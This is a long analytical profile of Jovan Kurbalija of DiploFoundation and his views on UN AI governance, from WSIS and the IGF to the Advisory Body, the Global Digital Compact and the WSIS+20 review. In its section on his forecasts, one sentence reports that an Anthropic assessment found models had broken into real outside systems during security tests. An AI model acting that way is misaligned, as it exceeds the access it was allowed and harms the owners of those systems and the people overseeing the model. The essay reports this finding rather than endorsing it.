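# Jovan Kurbalija on the United Nations and AI governance

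## Who is Jovan Kurbalija, and which UN processes does he comment on?

Jovan Kurbalija is a former diplomat from Serbia who directs DiploFoundation (Diplo), a non-profit organisation in Geneva that trains diplomats, many of them from small and developing countries. He specialises in how governments negotiate over digital technology. In recent years much of that negotiation has been about artificial intelligence. Part of it takes place at the United Nations, where governments have set up a panel of scientists to assess the evidence on AI and a yearly meeting to discuss what to do about it, though neither can make binding rules. Kurbalija comments on both in blog posts, yearly forecasts and online sessions, and has worked in or near UN digital negotiations for about twenty years.

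In 1992 Kurbalija founded a small unit for information technology and diplomacy at a diplomatic academy in Malta, which grew into DiploFoundation in 2002, according to the author's note in his textbook *An Introduction to Internet Governance*, which is now available in nine other languages. He also heads the Geneva Internet Platform, a Swiss-backed centre, run by Diplo, that helps diplomats keep up with digital policy. The biography on Diplo's policy-tracking site, Digital Watch's *Jovan Kurbalija*, also lists several UN roles. These matter most here because they explain what he knows and where his loyalties may lie.

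### WSIS, the IGF and the quarrel over who decides

The first of those roles came out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments could not agree on who should oversee the internet's shared systems, such as domain names. Between the two meetings, the UN convened a Working Group on Internet Governance to seek a solution, and Kurbalija was a member in 2004 and 2005. In a January 2025 session that Digital Watch (2025) transcribed, he called himself "one of the designers" at the group.

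In Tunis, governments asked the Secretary-General to convene what a UN release in Scoop, *Secretary-General Appoints Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel*, calls a "new forum for policy dialogue". This became the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly meeting where officials, engineers, companies and campaigners debate internet policy but do not negotiate treaties. Governments extended its mandate by ten years in December 2015. Kurbalija advised the forum's chairman from 2006 to 2010, and in 2013 and 2014 he sat on a committee of NETmundial, a conference on internet governance held in Brazil.

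Kurbalija uses two terms from that period throughout his comments on AI: "multilateral" and "multistakeholder". A process is multilateral if only governments decide, as in the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. It is multistakeholder if companies, technical experts and civil society also take part, as they do at the IGF. Supporters of the multistakeholder model usually argue that governments lack the expertise, since the people who build and study the technology mostly work elsewhere. Critics usually argue that large companies and rich countries can afford to send many people to an open meeting, while a small state may send one or none.

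In the January 2025 session, Kurbalija called the opposition between multilateral and multistakeholder approaches "a fake". He said it was dangerous for genuine multistakeholder work, because developing countries that have to pick a side "will choose what they know, which is multilateral". A diplomat from a small country had told him that at a huge gathering in Riyadh he was "one of the 4,000", whereas in Geneva or New York he was "one of 193". Kurbalija argued that such countries are drawn to governmental meetings because they have a seat there and know where to go, and that ideology has little to do with it.

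This is a good observation about how small missions behave, though it rests on conversations that nobody else can check. Calling the distinction "fake" goes too far. A participant in the same session expected a big fight at the General Assembly over whether the new AI bodies should belong to governments alone, and people do not fight over a distinction that makes no practical difference. Kurbalija granted that some countries hold firm positions on either side. His argument is about the countries in between, and it is plausible for them.

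### The High-level Panel and the road to the Advisory Body

His most important UN post for this subject began in 2018. In July of that year, Secretary-General António Guterres launched the 20-member High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Alibaba founder Jack Ma. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018) lists Kurbalija separately from the members, "ex officio", as Executive Director of the panel's secretariat, and gives the same title to Amandeep Singh Gill of India. Diplo's biography calls Kurbalija co-Executive Director between 2018 and 2019. So the two jointly ran the secretariat, a small donor-funded team in New York and Geneva, and Kurbalija took leave from Diplo to do it, according to *Jovan Kurbalija*, a profile by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank.

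The High-level Panel delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, in June 2019. The report covered AI among other topics, and its best-known line on AI was that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. It also offered three models for how countries might cooperate on digital policy. One of them, "IGF Plus", was a strengthened version of the forum Kurbalija had once advised.

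A year later, Guterres turned the report into a plan, the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020). In it, he counted more than 160 sets of AI principles around the world, with no common platform to bring them together. He wrote that developing countries were largely absent from the main discussions and that public authorities lacked the expertise to oversee AI. In response, he wrote, "I intend to establish a multi-stakeholder advisory body on global artificial intelligence cooperation". This led to the Advisory Body of 2023, which the UN's call for nominations, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, explicitly traces to the Roadmap. Guterres had first imagined a body of member states, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups, but he eventually convened 39 individuals who served in a personal capacity.

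Kurbalija therefore judges a process that he helped to start, though indirectly. He led the staff of a panel whose report prompted the Roadmap, but the proposal for an AI body appeared in the Roadmap itself, which was published after his UN post had ended.

Kurbalija's response to that proposal was measured. His June 2020 article for Diplo's blog, *Digital Roadmap*, ranked Guterres's promises by how firmly they were worded. A coalition on digital inclusion came at the top, under "I will establish", and the AI body came lower, under "I intend to establish". This diplomat's reading of the text was useful, since more than three years passed before the body met.

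In the same article he asked whether AI needed governance of its own at all, pointing out that the gaps Guterres had listed could apply to almost any digital issue. He took the Roadmap's promise to respect "existing mandates and institutions" as part of a wider shift towards handling AI under existing rules on human rights, liability, data protection and consumer protection. He cited a European Commission paper as a parallel, while noting that the EU was also considering new rules for high-risk uses. His reading proved a poor guide to where policy was heading, because the EU went on to pass a law specifically for AI and the UN created two standing bodies for it. The article does show Kurbalija's own preference for existing rules, which returns in his later comments.

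### What his position lets him see, and what it may hide

Through his career, Kurbalija has seen how ideas can fail inside the UN, including one that an outside commentator would probably not know about. During his time with the High-level Panel, he proposed that the IGF run a single help desk where a government could ask, for example, how to draft a child safety law, and get an answer from officials, companies and experts together. He said in January 2025 that the proposal was "completely diluted" into ordinary bureaucratic help desks.

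He also judges UN processes by a fairly consistent standard. The 2020 article ended by asking who could answer the growing number of calls from countries, companies and citizens for protection of their digital rights, and where. In his January 2026 forecast session, which appears in Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026), he raised much the same question through a case from Serbia. YouTube had removed a channel on which someone had built a business, the company ignored the complaint, and the government could do nothing. Kurbalija suggested that if UN meetings do not eventually help someone like that, it is hard to say what they are for. This standard is demanding, and perhaps unfair to bodies that were only meant to gather evidence and host discussion.

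Kurbalija could be biased either for or against the UN's work. He ran the High-level Panel's secretariat with Gill, so he has an obvious reason to think well of the panel's results. In January 2025 he defended Guterres's decision to act on digital governance, saying the Secretary-General "needed to do something". Gill is now the UN's Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Scientific Panel also names him as coordinator of that panel's secretariat, though it adds that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Kurbalija may go easy on a former colleague, which is a reason to read him with care, but their connection is not evidence that he has done so.

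His attachment to the older internet institutions probably matters more. He acknowledged it in the January 2026 session, saying that he came from the internet governance community and that, to a person with a hammer, "everything looks like a nail". Someone who spent years on WSIS and the IGF will tend to see new AI bodies as duplicates and ask why the old ones could not do the job. Sometimes that will be the right question, but this background can also make AI seem more like the internet of 2005 than it is.

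In January 2025, Kurbalija advised small states to press for AI-written reports from international meetings, so that a mission of three diplomats could follow as much as a mission of a hundred. Diplo produces such reports. Digital Watch's *Just-in-time reporting from the UN Security Council* describes how Diplo used them to cover two Security Council sessions in October 2024, with Swiss support. In 2026 he urged organisations to build their own AI systems, in a session that also promoted Diplo's course on how to do that. He is open about the connection, and the advice may well be sound, but he is recommending services that Diplo provides.

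### The UN steps in order

After the slow start, the steps on which he comments came quickly:

- 26 October 2023: Guterres convenes the Advisory Body.
- December 2023: the Advisory Body publishes its interim report.
- 19 September 2024: it publishes its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*.
- 22 September 2024: member states adopt the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex.
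- 26 August 2025: the General Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by resolution A/RES/79/325.
- 3 March 2026: the Scientific Panel holds its first meeting.
- 1 July 2026: the Scientific Panel releases a preliminary report.
- 6–7 July 2026: the first Global Dialogue takes place in Geneva.
- 2027: the next Global Dialogue meets in New York, and the Scientific Panel's first full report is due.

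The Advisory Body was temporary, and its work ended with the 2024 report. Its recommendations included two standing institutions, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which governments later wrote into the Compact, according to IISD (2025), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The process thus began with a multistakeholder group of experts advising the Secretary-General and led to a multilateral decision, which the General Assembly took by consensus.

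Guterres initiated most of these processes. He launched the High-level Panel, wrote the Roadmap and convened the Advisory Body. He is now stepping down after ten years in office, at a time that *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls critical for the field. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked governments to agree by next year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to an AFP story in The Express Tribune (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Kurbalija published his forecasts in January 2025 and January 2026, before this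 call, so they cannot be responses to it.

### How far the record of his views can be trusted

When a participant in the January 2025 session asked for Diplo's view of a new UN office, Kurbalija replied that "there is no Diplo view". He said the organisation takes no stance on policy because "you cannot be preacher and teacher and we are teachers". He then gave what he said was his own opinion. His statements are therefore best read as his alone. Near the end of the session, however, he blurred this distinction slightly by inviting the audience to ask Diplo's chatbot about the future of WSIS and the Compact, and to find out "what is the position and what we insist on".

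He mentioned a second chatbot, trained on his writing and Zoom calls, that answers questions in his place. He told listeners to let him know if they saw "a lot of hallucination". The chatbot's answers are not evidence of what he thinks.

The signed articles, such as the one from June 2020, are the most reliable sources. The session pages on Digital Watch call for more caution, because software appears to have written most of them. Diplo's reporting system, DiploAI, also supplied the transcript in EuroDIG's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025), which carries a disclaimer that the system generates its texts automatically and that their accuracy "cannot be guaranteed". The Digital Watch pages show signs of being generated the same way. The summary of the January 2025 session refers to a "hypothetical" Trump presidency, twelve days before the inauguration. It also has a section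 on agreement between speakers, although Kurbalija is the only speaker in it. The 2026 summary puts quotation marks around the claim that developing countries "may benefit from slower AI adoption", but in the transcript Kurbalija says that their slow entry into AI "could be, in this case, a blessing" if they invest in local knowledge and skills.

His words in the transcripts are much better evidence than the summaries, but the transcripts have faults, some of which are easy to correct. For example, "GDPR", the EU's privacy law, appears in a list of diplomatic successes of 2024 where he can only have meant the Global Digital Compact, and WSIS is transcribed as "Versys" or "versus".

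Speech attributed to the wrong person is harder to spot. In the 2025 session, Kurbalija read questions aloud from the chat, and the software attributed them to him. A prediction that Russia would push hard to undo compromises on multistakeholder governance appears to be his, but it came from a participant called Nick, and Kurbalija answered that he had no insight into the matter. In a passage under Kurbalija's name in the 2026 transcript, the speaker complains that nobody thinks about human rights once a policy makes money. The speaker must have been the moderator, because he or she ends by asking, "what do you foresee, Jovan?"

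## What did he make of the Advisory Body and its report?

The Advisory Body had about a year to work out how the world should govern AI, and it published an interim report and a final one. Kurbalija has made no known comment on the body or either report. He wrote a post on AI risks a few weeks after Guterres launched the body, and gave his yearly forecast three weeks after the interim report came out, but neither the post nor the published summary of the forecast mentions the body. In these years he also explained how governments should rank the risks of AI and which parts of the technology they should regulate. Both ideas bear directly on what the Advisory Body proposed, though the comparisons below are not Kurbalija's own.

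### The diagnosis and the seven recommendations

The interim report was an outline. Its centrepiece, according to a press release from the UN AI Advisory Body (2023), was a list of seven functions that an international system should perform, such as scanning for new risks and helping countries share data, computing power and talent. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* drew two core problems from the report: power over AI is concentrated, and AI's harms fall unevenly. It also found the five guiding principles too general to use without further work.

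According to the United Nations, the members of its AI Advisory Body then consulted more than 2,000 people in five months and wrote the final report in under three months. The report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), represents a majority consensus, so no member had to endorse every point.

The Advisory Body concluded that the world has "a global governance deficit with respect to AI". David Souter quotes the passages that explain this phrase in a commentary on a website of the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation. The members wrote that people have discussed ethics and principles at length, but that the norms and institutions are new and "full of gaps", and that the people who make decisions about AI do not have to answer for the consequences. They argued that the world could not leave such a technology to markets alone, or to a few companies and countries.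 They added that nobody yet understands AI well enough to control its outputs fully or to predict how it will develop.

They made seven recommendations:

1. **Scientific panel:** independent experts who report regularly on what AI can do and what risks it brings.
2. **Policy dialogue:** regular UN meetings where governments and others compare their approaches to AI.
3. **Standards exchange:** a place where standards bodies, companies and civil society work towards common technical standards.
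4. **Capacity development network:** linked centres that offer expertise, computing power and training data to those who lack them.
5. **Global fund:** money and other support for countries that cannot afford to take part in AI development.
6. **Global data framework:** common definitions, principles and standards for the data that developers use to train AI.
7. **AI office:** a small unit in the UN Secretariat to coordinate this work and advise the Secretary-General.

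None of these is a rule about what AI may do. The Advisory Body proposed ways to gather evidence, hold discussions and share resources.

### Extinction, exclusion and existing risks

Kurbalija's *How can we deal with AI risks?* came out about a week after Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It sorted the dangers of AI by how soon they might arrive and how much is known about them. Job losses, fake videos, misuse in education and new cyber threats were already familiar, and he thought existing law could often deal with them. Within five to ten years, a few big companies might control all AI knowledge, as they already control people's data, and so gain power over business and politics. He thought competition law could help if governments chose to act. A possible AI threat to humanity's survival was the most distant danger, and hard to govern because so much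 about it is uncertain. He later called these three groups existing, exclusion and extinction risks.

He complained that public debate concentrated on long-term risks. He wrote that the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at the summit, focused heavily on these, mentioned short-term risks only in passing and left out medium-term ones. He wanted governments to address every kind of risk, including extinction, and suggested borrowing scenario building and the precautionary principle from climate policy.

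Kurbalija's complaint about monopoly is fair, but his three classes of risk leave a gap. The declaration also expressed concern about advanced AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. If someone used AI to design a dangerous virus, the outbreak might kill millions without threatening human survival, and it would have little to do with jobs, education or media, or with a company monopolising knowledge. A government that planned only for his three classes could miss this risk.

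The Advisory Body did better by Kurbalija's standard than the governments at Bletchley had, because it identified concentrated power as one of the main problems.

In a January 2025 session transcribed by Digital Watch, Kurbalija described how attention had shifted since May 2023, when leading scientists were signing letters warning that AI could destroy humanity. By January 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sounded much calmer at Davos, and concern about jobs, education and media was growing. By the end of 2024, existing risks had become the main focus. Kurbalija saw the same change in the AI summits. Bletchley was mainly about extinction, the next meeting, in Korea, was less so, and the programme for Paris in February 2025 dealt with development, open source and shared AI resources.

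Diplo tracked this by using its own AI system to count media mentions of each risk and by analysing policy documents. When Kurbalija described the method, he gave no figures and did not explain which publications Diplo included or how the software sorted articles that touched on several risks. The trend is believable, since the summit agendas moved the same way. But a count of mentions measures how much people discuss a risk, not whether the danger has changed. His phrase for the trend, a shrinking "bubble of extinction risk", makes the two easy to confuse. He also said that exclusion risk was getting much less attention than existing risk, so the decline in talk of extinction had not brought much attention to the monopoly problem he had raised in 2023.

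The risk of catastrophic harm from AI has since returned to the UN's agenda. In *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, a UN News preview of the first Global Dialogue, Kawamori (2026) opened by asking whether AI could benefit everyone without causing such harm.

### The governance pyramid

Kurbalija's other tool, also presented in January 2025, is a drawing of the four layers at which governments can regulate AI. The bottom layer is hardware, meaning chips and the electricity they need. The second is data and knowledge, and the third is algorithms, in which he includes the computing power that runs them. The top layer is the uses of AI.

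He would start at the top, with how people use AI, as governments did with the internet. They regulated what people did online but only lightly regulated technical standards such as TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data. He thinks that choice led to the internet's "almost miraculous" growth. He also appeals to a principle he traces to Hammurabi's law, that whoever runs an activity, whether it involves AI or a local shop, should be responsible for its gains and risks.

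When Kurbalija's students call for an AI treaty, he asks them to draft it on one page, article by article, to see whether it is possible. He advised a participant who raised the same idea to look at the underlying problem, such as hate speech, defamation or the protection of indigenous knowledge, and ask whether rules on it already exist.

Another participant asked about technology with both civilian and military uses, and Kurbalija took drones as his example. A government could regulate an army drone that recognises targets at several layers. At the hardware layer it could restrict the chips, but a delivery drone may need the same ones. At the data layer it could control the training images, which might protect privacy but would not settle who answers for an unlawful strike. It could also test or license the recognition software. Kurbalija did not discuss chips or images, but he said he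 was "very skeptical" about regulating algorithms. He focused on how the drones are used. If the invented state of Ruritania attacks a neighbour with AI drones, he said, Ruritania is responsible under the Hague and Geneva Conventions and human rights law. He accepted that this is easier to say than to implement, but asked how well countries were implementing the rules that existed before AI.

War is a favourable example for Kurbalija, because the law is old and the responsible party is usually a state. Even there, the law applies before anyone uses a weapon. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to check, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use. For a drone that chooses targets by software, a serious check has to cover the software, so the law he relies on already applies to the algorithm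 layer.

He also used DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to argue against regulating algorithms. He said it had trained a model that rivalled the best American ones for about $5 million, on an older generation of Nvidia chips. That figure covers the final training run and leaves out earlier research. DeepSeek's example is good evidence against rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power, since a cheap model could be just as capable and escape them. It is not an argument against testing what a model can do, because such tests work the same way whatever the training cost. If capable models are cheap, there will be more to test because more people can build them. Kurbalija acknowledged that his view was "very controversial", given how many people work on checking algorithms and on AI safety.

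The Advisory Body put much of its effort into the lower layers. Its fund and capacity network would help poorer countries obtain computing power and data, its data framework concerns the data layer, and its standards exchange mostly concerns how developers build and test systems. No recommendation deals mainly with particular uses of AI, which is where Kurbalija prefers to begin. This may reflect what the UN can do, since national governments already regulate medicine, policing and employment.

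### Why he says "knowledge" and not "data"

Kurbalija deliberately added the word "knowledge" to the data layer. Data is "just ingredients", he said in the January 2026 session that Digital Watch (2026) transcribed. When an AI tool summarises a video call, the tool's owner captures the participants' insights and reflections as well as the raw data. In 2025 he had pointed to early signs that the law was moving in this direction, including the New York Times court case over AI and a Tennessee law that protects singers from voice imitation.

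The distinction is useful because data protection law mostly covers information about identifiable people. A foreign ministry's analysis of a negotiation may contain very little of that, yet be among the most valuable things the ministry has. According to Entrepreneur, the Advisory Body's framework would set common standards for training data, promote transparency and support local AI ecosystems. This could help with part of the problem, but a ministry that feeds its analysis into a foreign company's AI system would also need other protection.

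It is less clear who should own the knowledge. In Digital Watch's *AI and Digital Predictions for 2024 report* (2024), an AI-generated summary of his forecast that year, Kurbalija holds that knowledge two people create should belong to them, and that knowledge should remain the common heritage of mankind. These principles can conflict. Creators who own their knowledge can refuse to let a company train on it, but if knowledge belongs to everyone, the company may have as good a claim as anybody to use it, provided that it does not lock others out. Lawmakers would have to choose between the principles, or at least specify which kinds of knowledge each covers.

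His concern for knowledge also affects what he thinks poor countries should ask for. He told a Ghanaian participant in January 2025 that African governments should keep pressing for computing resources but should not treat them as a "magic formula". They could strengthen universities and preserve oral knowledge and local philosophies such as Ubuntu without much technology. The *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* had similarly warned that technical solutions struggle when they do not reflect the experience of communities and local decision makers. However, the most concrete help in the body's final recommendations is money, training, computing power and data.

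### The plateau that did not come

Kurbalija's low ranking of extinction risk fits his view of where AI is heading. In January 2025 he said that AI was "becoming much more controllable" after a period of hype. A year later he argued that the huge investment in data centres made no sense, because language models had reached their conceptual, mathematical and technical limits. Companies could buy more Nvidia chips, he said, but "you won't get better inference and better answers".

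In a related forecast, he said that agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, "won't be the critical development" of 2026. He told listeners to watch three other things: AI becoming a commodity, small models that run on an organisation's own servers or even on a phone, and open-source AI.

The plateau did not come. Andreas Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settles how quickly a computer can multiply two very large matrices, or grids of numbers, a basic operation in computing. For n-by-n grids, the number of steps grows as about n to the power of 2.25. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to end at 2. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside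 researchers have since proved it again. The November paper showed that no faster method exists, with the exponent formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Kurbalija could reply that his claim was about chips, and that such results may come from better training methods. But he also said that AI was "not getting substantively better", which was wrong. The forecast about agents looks poor too, since *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into real outside systems during security tests.

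A theorem about matrices weakens one reason for treating the risk of extinction as remote, though it does not make extinction likely. It weakens that reason because the systems people worry about would have to be more capable than today's, and capability is still rising quickly.

Kurbalija could fairly reply that most of the rules he wants do not depend on his forecast. People can lose their jobs to AI, and a few companies can gather the world's knowledge, whether or not the models improve. Fast progress would make that concentration worse, because countries without access to the best systems would fall further behind the companies that own them. In his 2023 post, he had already asked governments to deal with all the risks together.

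This reply works for existing and exclusion risks, but it does not justify his doubts about regulating algorithms. If developers keep producing models with abilities nobody has seen before, somebody needs to examine those models before they cause harm, and a rule that assigns responsibility for how models are used mostly applies after the harm has occurred.

### Two other critics of the report

Other commentators addressed the final report directly. Global Partners Digital, which had supported the members' work throughout, concluded in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) that the result was less ambitious than the interim report had promised. Its concern was how much the UN would take on. Kurbalija's tools concern which risks and layers the UN should work on, and more ambitious institutions could still choose the wrong ones.

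Assaad (2024), in *The United Nations has a plan to govern AI*, came closer to his concerns. She asked whether the UN had believed the industry's hype, a worry that also runs through Kurbalija's forecasts. She called the report a positive step but found imbalanced and contradictory claims in it, and no consistent idea of what AI is. The pyramid would help with that inconsistency, because anyone who uses it has to say whether "AI" means the chips, the data, the model or its uses.

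## How does he judge the Global Digital Compact and the Pact for the Future?

Kurbalija mostly welcomed the Global Digital Compact, on the condition that governments connect it with WSIS. Governments adopted the Compact three days after the Advisory Body published its final report. But the report's two best-known ideas, a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue, were already in the Compact's first draft of 1 April 2024, according to a history of the negotiations in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*.

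### What governments agreed on AI

The Compact covers digital policy as a whole, from internet access to data. AI is the last of the five objectives in the adopted text, the United Nations' *Annex I*. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, lists the promises on AI in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. Governments promise to assess where AI is heading, help different countries' rules work together, and help developing countries build, use and govern AI. They also promise to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight", to create the Scientific Panel, and to start the Global Dialogue.

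The Compact is not legally binding and does not oblige any government to restrict an AI system. Davies (2024) described it in Euronews as a commitment to discuss AI governance and the responsibilities of technology companies.

Of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations, the panel and the dialogue came through best, though the Advisory Body had wanted the dialogue twice a year and the Compact sets no frequency. The other five came out weaker:

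- **Global fund:** governments asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity-building.
- **Standards exchange:** they called on standards bodies to work together, but created no exchange.
- **Capacity development network:** they promised partnerships and training without the network of centres.
- **Global data framework:** they asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), a UN body that also follows up WSIS, to set up a working group.
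- **AI office:** they asked for a proposal for an office covering digital technology in general, based on the existing tech envoy's team.

Governments were readier to study and discuss AI than to pay for anything or share data.

### A good year for diplomats

In the January 2025 session that Digital Watch transcribed, Kurbalija said that diplomacy "did relatively well in 2024". He cited the Pact, the Compact, the UN Cybercrime Convention (a treaty that helps countries investigate computer crime together) and two General Assembly resolutions on AI. The United States proposed one on sustainable development, China proposed one on capacity-building, and each supported the other's. He acknowledged that people could ask whether the results were the "least common denominator", but he credited diplomats for reaching any agreement in such a divided world.

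The Pact came close to failing. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), more than ten states broke the "silence procedure" on the Compact, under which a draft stands unless somebody objects by a deadline. Russia then submitted an amendment to the Pact as the summit opened, with Belarus and North Korea among its sponsors. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it. When a participant in the January session brought up the vote, Kurbalija said it had surprised people, because experienced diplomats do not usually force a vote they know they will lose. He guessed that Russia had some other purpose but did not say what.

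His list also mixes binding and non-binding agreements. The Cybercrime Convention will bind the states that ratify it, and human rights groups opposed it because they feared it would help governments spy on critics. The AI resolutions bind nobody, so Washington and Beijing gave up little by supporting each other. The resolutions show that the two governments could still cooperate on AI at the UN in 2024, but that is little evidence that they could cooperate on harder questions.

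Kurbalija was gloomier a year later, in the January 2026 session, also transcribed by Digital Watch. He mentioned that morning's news that the United States would withdraw financial support from quite a few organisations in Geneva. He still thought the Cybercrime Convention was a good development, but said of the UN's security discussions, "I don't know if these discussions are making us more secure." He was now asking what agreements achieved, which is a harder and better test than counting them, as he had done in 2025.

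### Shorter texts, and three drafts made with AI

Kurbalija also thinks that governance documents have become too long. For the January 2025 session, he surveyed famous legal texts, including the Code of Hammurabi, Magna Carta, the Habeas Corpus Act and the Bill of Rights, and found them "relatively short and to the point". He praised the WSIS documents for the same reason, especially the Tunis Agenda of 2005, which he called simple in style and "not that long".

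The Tunis Agenda has 122 numbered paragraphs, more than the Compact has. The older comparisons don't help him much either. Magna Carta was a settlement between one king and his barons, whereas a UN text needs the agreement of 193 governments, many of which will want a sentence of their own. A small state may value that sentence more than a document that is quick to read.

In 2026, Kurbalija gave the better example of a 120-page policy report on AI that he had recently read. The organisation that issued it had left in the prompts used to produce it with AI. He said a diplomat would have to read all of it, because page 56 might contain something dangerous for their country. AI has made long reports easy to produce, but a small foreign ministry still has to find someone to read them.

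Vagueness seems a more serious fault in the Compact than length. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* reports criticism that the wording grew vaguer with each revision as negotiators looked for consensus. Sorina Teleanu of Diplo followed those revisions in a book of the same title, published 47 days after the summit. According to its preface, reproduced in Diplo's *Just-in-time publication* (2024), the number of concrete targets fell as the drafts advanced, and negotiators who got stuck often went back to "agreed language" from earlier UN documents. The preface is written in the first person but is unsigned there, so its opinions cannot safely be attributed to Kurbalija.

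In March 2024, shortly before the official first draft, Diplo published three versions of the Compact of its own, which appear in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024). DiploAI, its in-house system, wrote two of them, of 1,043 and 2,706 words, after a two-day diplomatic meeting in Geneva. It drew on notes from the meeting, participants' exchanges with a chatbot about the Compact, and a few hundred documents that experts had annotated. Experts then checked the drafts for major "hallucinations", meaning things the software had made up.

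Twenty-two students at a summer school in the Netherlands in August 2023 wrote the remaining version, with some help from AI. They negotiated in eight delegations representing, among others, China, the African Union and the private sector.

Diplo called its method experimental and stated no aim beyond trying it out. The trial had mixed results. The two AI drafts sound like UN documents and are just as repetitive. The longer one contains the same promise twice, in almost the same words, that digital cooperation will be culturally sensitive and locally relevant. Neither draft includes a scientific panel or a global dialogue on AI, although both ideas were in the official draft ten days later. The students were bolder, calling for safety studies before AI systems reach the market and mandatory reporting of harms. They also wanted a single contact point for requests for help with digital policy,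 much like the help desk Kurbalija had once proposed for the IGF.

### The marathon and the sprint

The longer AI draft contained one demand that Kurbalija himself made ten months later, to anchor the Compact in the WSIS review. In January 2025 he said that WSIS and the Working Group on Internet Governance had done a great deal for the growth of the internet, but that engagement with new processes and actors had been too limited for the past five to ten years. He said the Compact brought "new adrenaline" into a rather sleepy field. He called WSIS a successful marathon, and the Compact and the High-level Panel, whose secretariat he had helped to run, a sprint "which was needed".

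He did not want the Global Digital Compact to become a permanent second process. He said parallel systems would be a mistake and that the review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) due that year offered a chance to make things simpler, "especially for small and developing countries".

The burden he had in mind would fall on, for example, a small state with three diplomats in Geneva who also cover trade, health and human rights. WSIS already gives them a yearly forum, the CSTD's yearly session and the IGF. The Compact adds negotiations in New York, the Global Dialogue, progress reports and its own review. Each of these comes with drafts to read and consultations to attend. A large mission can assign a different person to each process, but a small one has to choose. If its diplomats miss a negotiation, the wording may reappear in another process as "agreed language" that is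 hard to reopen.

Still, there is a good case for a separate track. The IGF does not negotiate, and governments wrote the founding WSIS texts some twenty years before the Compact. In the Compact, they agreed to create two AI bodies. The General Assembly settled the terms for both eleven months later, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) from CADE, a civil society project that Diplo leads. If governments had waited for the WSIS review, they would not have reached the subject until December 2025.

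Supporters of the Compact go further. South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), from a think tank of developing countries, calls it the "first truly multilateral instrument" to deal with digital governance comprehensively, though it also finds considerable confusion about how the Compact fits with existing UN processes. In *Global Digital Compact* (2024), Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called the Compact's AI section "the first truly universal agreement" on governing AI internationally. That is too strong, because UNESCO's member states had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 and the General Assembly had passed the American and Chinese resolutions earlier in 2024, so older UN bodies could already agree on principles for AI. The Compact's real addition was the decision to create two institutions. That decision justifies the sprint, which Kurbalija had accepted anyway,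 but it is a weaker argument for keeping two sets of reports and reviews afterwards.

### What the WSIS review joined up

Kurbalija's call for convergence was fairly mainstream. The Compact's first draft had called for the WSIS review to work out how WSIS could support the Compact, and most member states wanted the two aligned, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. Russia also objected to parallel processes, but its objection was to the Compact. A call for "no parallel systems" can therefore be an argument for efficiency or a way to get rid of the newer agreement. Kurbalija had praised the Compact, so he clearly meant it as an argument for efficiency.

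The review ended on 17 December 2025, when the General Assembly adopted its outcome by consensus. Digital Watch's *Weekly #243 What the WSIS+20 outcome means for global digital governance?* (2025) reports that the outcome made the IGF a permanent UN body and promised it a stronger secretariat and sustainable funding. Kurbalija had said in January that whether the IGF produced outputs, including recommendations, would be "make or break" for many small and developing countries. The changes that Digital Watch lists are mostly about participation, preparation and money rather than outputs.

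Governments asked the UN agencies responsible for each WSIS theme to link their work to Compact commitments. They also asked the United Nations Group on the Information Society, which brings those agencies together, for a joint roadmap in 2026. Kurbalija's habit of reading UN verbs closely is useful here. The Economic and Social Council had earlier recommended a roadmap to "integrate" Compact commitments into the WSIS architecture, in the words of CADE's *ECOSOC adopts CSTD draft resolution on WSIS outcomes implementation*. In the final text, quoted in ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*, the roadmap should "strengthen coherence" between the two, and the agencies must prepare it "within existing mandates and resources". Governments thus chose to coordinate the two processes rather than merge them, and offered no extra money.

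Governments will still review the Compact and WSIS separately, the Compact in 2027 and WSIS in 2035. But they encouraged the 2027 meeting to look at how well the two fit together, according to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20*.

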